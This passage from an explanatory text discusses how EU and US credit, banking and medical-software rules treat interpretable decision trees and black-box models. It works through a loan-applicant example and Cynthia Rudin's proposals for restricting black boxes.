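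Rosa's lender could probably comply by sending her its three questions and her answers. A printout of a tree with 10,000 leaves would probably fail for the same reason as a complicated formula, so under this ruling a model's size matters more than whether it is a tree. The lender could also tell Rosa that either a higher income or ten more months in her job would have got her the loan. Rudin doubts that such statements are enough for high-stakes decisions, partly because what counts as the smallest change depends on the person. For example, waiting ten months may be easier than earning more for some applicants but not for others.

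The Court says the right in Article 15 exists so that people can check that a company is using correct data lawfully and can contest its decision. This is procedural fairness, so a lender could satisfy Article 15 with a tree that predicts badly or refuses far more people from one group, as long as it explained the tree truthfully.

### The AI Act and its new dates

The EU's AI Act of 2024 requires more. It classes most systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk, and Article 13 requires high-risk systems to be "sufficiently transparent to enable deployers to interpret a system's output". A deployer is an organisation that uses the system, such as a lender that has bought its model from a software company. The software company must supply instructions covering the system's accuracy and known risks, and Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness. Interpreting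 an output requires less than following the whole model, so a lender might be able to interpret a black box's scores if it knew what each score meant and how often the scores were wrong.

Article 13 does not directly help Rosa, but Article 86 lets people ask the deployer of a high-risk system to explain the system's role in a decision and the decision's main elements if the system affects them significantly and, in their view, adversely. Agent Liability EU's *EU AI Act Article 86*, a guide for deployers, notes that this right, unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, covers decisions in which a human takes part. A lender therefore could not avoid it by having a loan officer sign every refusal.

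The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the high-risk rules, which were due to apply from August 2026. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses such as credit assessment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own safety laws. Legislators blamed delays in preparing technical standards and in setting up national bodies to check compliance.

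Article 86 is in a different chapter and kept its original date of 2 August 2026. It may have little effect before December 2027, because it covers only high-risk systems and the provisions that define them do not apply until then. Even then, the Act will cover a private lender's existing system only if the system's design changes significantly after that date. Retraining can replace every question in a tree, so lenders will need to know whether retraining counts as a significant change.

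The 2026 regulation also widens permission to use sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity, when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. This could matter more for equal outcomes than the transparency rules, since measuring a gap in approval rates between groups requires such data.

### What an American lender must tell Rosa

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) prohibits discrimination in lending. Regulation B, which implements it, requires a lender to notify an applicant of its decision within 30 days of receiving a complete application. A lender that refuses credit must give specific reasons or tell the applicant that she can ask for them. It may not simply cite its internal standards or a failure to reach the qualifying score, according to the regulation as quoted in BankersOnline's *Reg B adverse action*.

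The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency responsible for the regulation, gives the details in its official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*. The lender must disclose the principal reasons, and these must accurately describe the factors it considered or scored. It must include every principal reason, even if the applicant would not see how it relates to repayment. There is no fixed number of reasons, though the CFPB thinks more than four are unlikely to help. The lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so it can write "length of residence" without adding that the residence was too short.

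Rosa's clean payment record is the redundant answer on her path, so the principal reasons are her income and her length of employment. A program that copied the whole path into the letter would also list "payment record" as a reason. Because the letter need not explain how each factor counted, Rosa would assume that the lender had found missed payments. The path contains the reasons the law requires, but the lender has to remove the redundant answer.

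The lender probably cannot leave out income either, because income was also a principal reason. But the lender need not disclose the income threshold or the two-year requirement, so Rosa would learn less from a lawful letter than from the tree.

For scoring systems, the CFPB accepts two ways of choosing the reasons. Both select the factors on which the applicant's points fall furthest below the average, taken either over all applicants or over those who scored at or just above the pass mark. The point-score version of the lender's tree gives 2 points for a higher income, 1 for a clean record and 1 for two years in the job, with a pass mark of 2. Rosa has no points for income or employment.

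Half of all applicants have the higher income, so the average income score across all applicants is 1 point. The average for employment is at most 0.78, because at least 220 of the 1,000 applicants have been in their job for less than two years. Rosa therefore falls furthest short on income when compared with all applicants. Among applicants with exactly 2 points, 180 earned them through a clean record and two years in the job. If fewer than 90 others earned theirs through income alone, Rosa falls furthest short on employment when compared with this group. Neither method selects her payment record, because she has full points for it.

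The order hardly matters when there are only two reasons, but when a model uses 23 factors and the letter lists four, the choice of method could determine which reasons the applicant learns. A random forest has no points to compare, so the lender would have to rely on a post-hoc explanation and could name a factor that did not cause the refusal. The law does not forbid using a forest, but a small tree makes compliance much easier.

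### What American regulators have withdrawn

In 2022 the CFPB told lenders in a circular that using complex algorithms did not excuse them from giving specific reasons. A second circular, which Compliance Alliance reproduces, warned that overly broad or vague reasons would break the law. According to the CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance*, the agency withdrew both on 12 May 2025. The duty comes from the regulation, which remains in force, so a lender that uses a forest of decision trees must still give accurate reasons, but it has less official guidance on how specific they must be.

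The change to disparate impact was larger. For decades Regulation B recognised an "effects test", under which a lender could break the law without intending to discriminate if it could not justify a practice that had a discriminatory effect. In April 2026 the CFPB removed the test and stated that ECOA does not provide for it. Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* (2026) reports that the agency had never taken this position and adopted the rule as proposed despite about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed.

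The new rule took effect on 21 July 2026. Four organisations, including the National Fair Housing Alliance, are challenging it in court, arguing that the statute itself permits disparate-impact claims. They did not ask the judge to suspend the rule in the meantime, and the two sides will file arguments until 12 January 2027 (Consumer Finance Monitor, 2026). According to the same source, the losing side will likely appeal and the case will probably reach the Supreme Court.

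In the loan example, the tree approves 77% of group A and 54.5% of group D without using group membership. Under the old test, the lender might have had to justify its income question. Under the revised regulation, it doesn't have to unless someone shows that it meant to discriminate. Rosa can still demand reasons for her own refusal. Federal credit rules thus still protect an applicant's right to reasons, which a readable tree serves well, but for now they no longer protect groups from unintended disparities, which can be found only with data on outcomes.

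### Guidance on banks' models

On 17 April 2026, American bank regulators replaced their 2011 guidance with the *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which the Federal Reserve issued jointly with two other agencies. It recommends testing a model before use, comparing its outputs with what later happens and monitoring it as conditions change. It also treats complexity as a source of risk. To examine a model's design, a bank can evaluate the theory behind it, but the regulators accept that "interpretability measures or benchmarking to other models" may be more practical in some cases.

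The guidance is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The regulators will not criticise a bank just for not following it, but they can still act if poor handling of models leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from one of the other two agencies, also rescinds the OCC's 1997 guidance on credit-scoring models and announces an upcoming request for information about banks' use of AI.

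It is unclear whether the guidance covers the lender's tree. The regulators define a model as a "complex quantitative method" and exclude rule-based processes with no statistical theory behind them. The tree has only three questions, so it may not be complex enough to qualify, but a statistical program chose them, so the exclusion may not apply either. If a bank decided that a tree was too simple to count as a model, it might skip the monitoring that would show when the tree had stopped working.

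The guidance defines model risk as the potential for adverse financial consequences, which in practice means mostly the bank's own losses. The 80 bad loans in the example fit that definition well, but the 110 good payers the tree would refuse count only as lost business.

### Software that a clinician can check

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices in the United States, including some software. A 2016 law exempts certain programs that advise health professionals. One condition, as quoted by the law firm Hooper Lundy, is that the software must let the professional "independently review the basis" for its recommendations, so that she does not rely primarily on them. Software that does not meet this condition may be subject to the FDA's controls for devices.

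This rule comes closest of them all to rewarding readable models, because software can escape regulation if a clinician can check its reasoning. It relies on much the same argument that links transparency to reliability, namely that an informed reader will catch the mistakes. In the apartment-price experiments, however, people who could see a model's weights were sometimes worse at correcting its large errors.

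A program can pass without being readable throughout. *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) sets out the FDA's current interpretation. According to the National Law Review's summary, the FDA recommends that developers provide details including the intended users and patients, the information the program needs, a plain-language account of how they built and validated the algorithm, and the relevant facts about the patient, including what is unknown. A developer could supply much of this for a black box, but it might not let a doctor check the basis for one patient's recommendation.

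Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) reports that software for time-critical decisions may also fail the review test, and that the FDA has not explained which decisions are time-critical. A nurse could check the three questions in the 1984 heart-attack tree in seconds, but a program that used the tree might still lose the exemption if the FDA considered the decisions time-critical.

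### Rudin's two proposals

Rudin would go further than any of these rules. Under her stronger proposal, nobody should deploy a black box for certain high-stakes decisions when an interpretable model performs equally well. Companies would have to make sure that no such model existed before selling a black box, and Rudin suggests treating a violation as a form of false advertising. Her weaker proposal would let organisations introduce black boxes if they reported how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. Buyers could then judge whether any extra accuracy was worth the loss of transparency.

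Companies would object that they need secrecy to earn a return on their models. Rudin agrees that this is a major obstacle and thinks only policy can overcome it. She proposes paying developers a lump sum for an interpretable model and then releasing it to the public, which she thinks would attract academics and charitable foundations. She also argues that secrecy gives companies poor incentives, because they profit from a model without necessarily being responsible for its individual predictions. For example, a prisoner may serve years too long because of a mistake in a complicated score such as COMPAS, without any penalty for the company that sold it.

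Rudin concedes that such a rule, applied too broadly, could deprive society of useful inventions. BreezoMeter, for example, might not have developed its air-quality technology if it had been required to reveal its models. During the California wildfires of 2018, Google used a BreezoMeter model that rated the air as ideal for outdoor activities while people were finding ash on their cars. A free government index would have given a reliable answer in that case.

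Another objection is that people will game a rule once they know it. Rudin replies that a system open to gaming was probably badly designed. If a credit score measured creditworthiness properly, people could raise their scores only by becoming more creditworthy, and publishing the rule would encourage them to do so.

This answer works well for features that directly affect repayment, such as the size of an applicant's debts. It is weaker for features that are only correlated with repayment, as time in the job may be. Lenders mostly choose features because they predict well, and Rudin's standard would require them to know which ones also cause repayment. Still, using secrecy to prevent gaming has a serious drawback, since it also stops honest applicants from finding mistakes.

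Interpretable models can also cost more to build because they may require long computations and people who know the field. Many organisations have no analysts with the right training. Rudin answers that in high-stakes decisions, building an interpretable model costs less than using a flawed one. That is plausible for a court system or a large bank, but a small lender would pay for the analysts while its applicants received much of the benefit.

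The hardest problem may be deciding when two models perform equally well. Rudin does not say who would decide this or how small the difference must be. In the FICO contest, the readable model was as accurate as the best black box, so a ban on black boxes would have applied. On the German credit data, XGBoost was clearly better than the single trees, but an additive model might have matched it. A regulator would have to decide which types of readable model to try, how thoroughly to search for a good one, and whether to compare overall accuracy or errors in each group. It would also need to define "interpretable" for each field.

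The reporting duty avoids some of these difficulties because nobody has to declare the models equal. But a company that wants to sell a black box has little reason to build a strong interpretable model for comparison, and could report the accuracy of a hastily built decision tree. Rudin expects the risk of criticism to keep companies careful. This check would work better if outsiders could obtain the data and try to beat the reported figure, as entrants did in FICO's contest.

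None of the European or American rules described here adopts either proposal. The bank guidance comes closest. It suggests that a bank might compare its model with others, but the bank can choose a different check, and it does not have to include a readable model in the comparison or publish the result.
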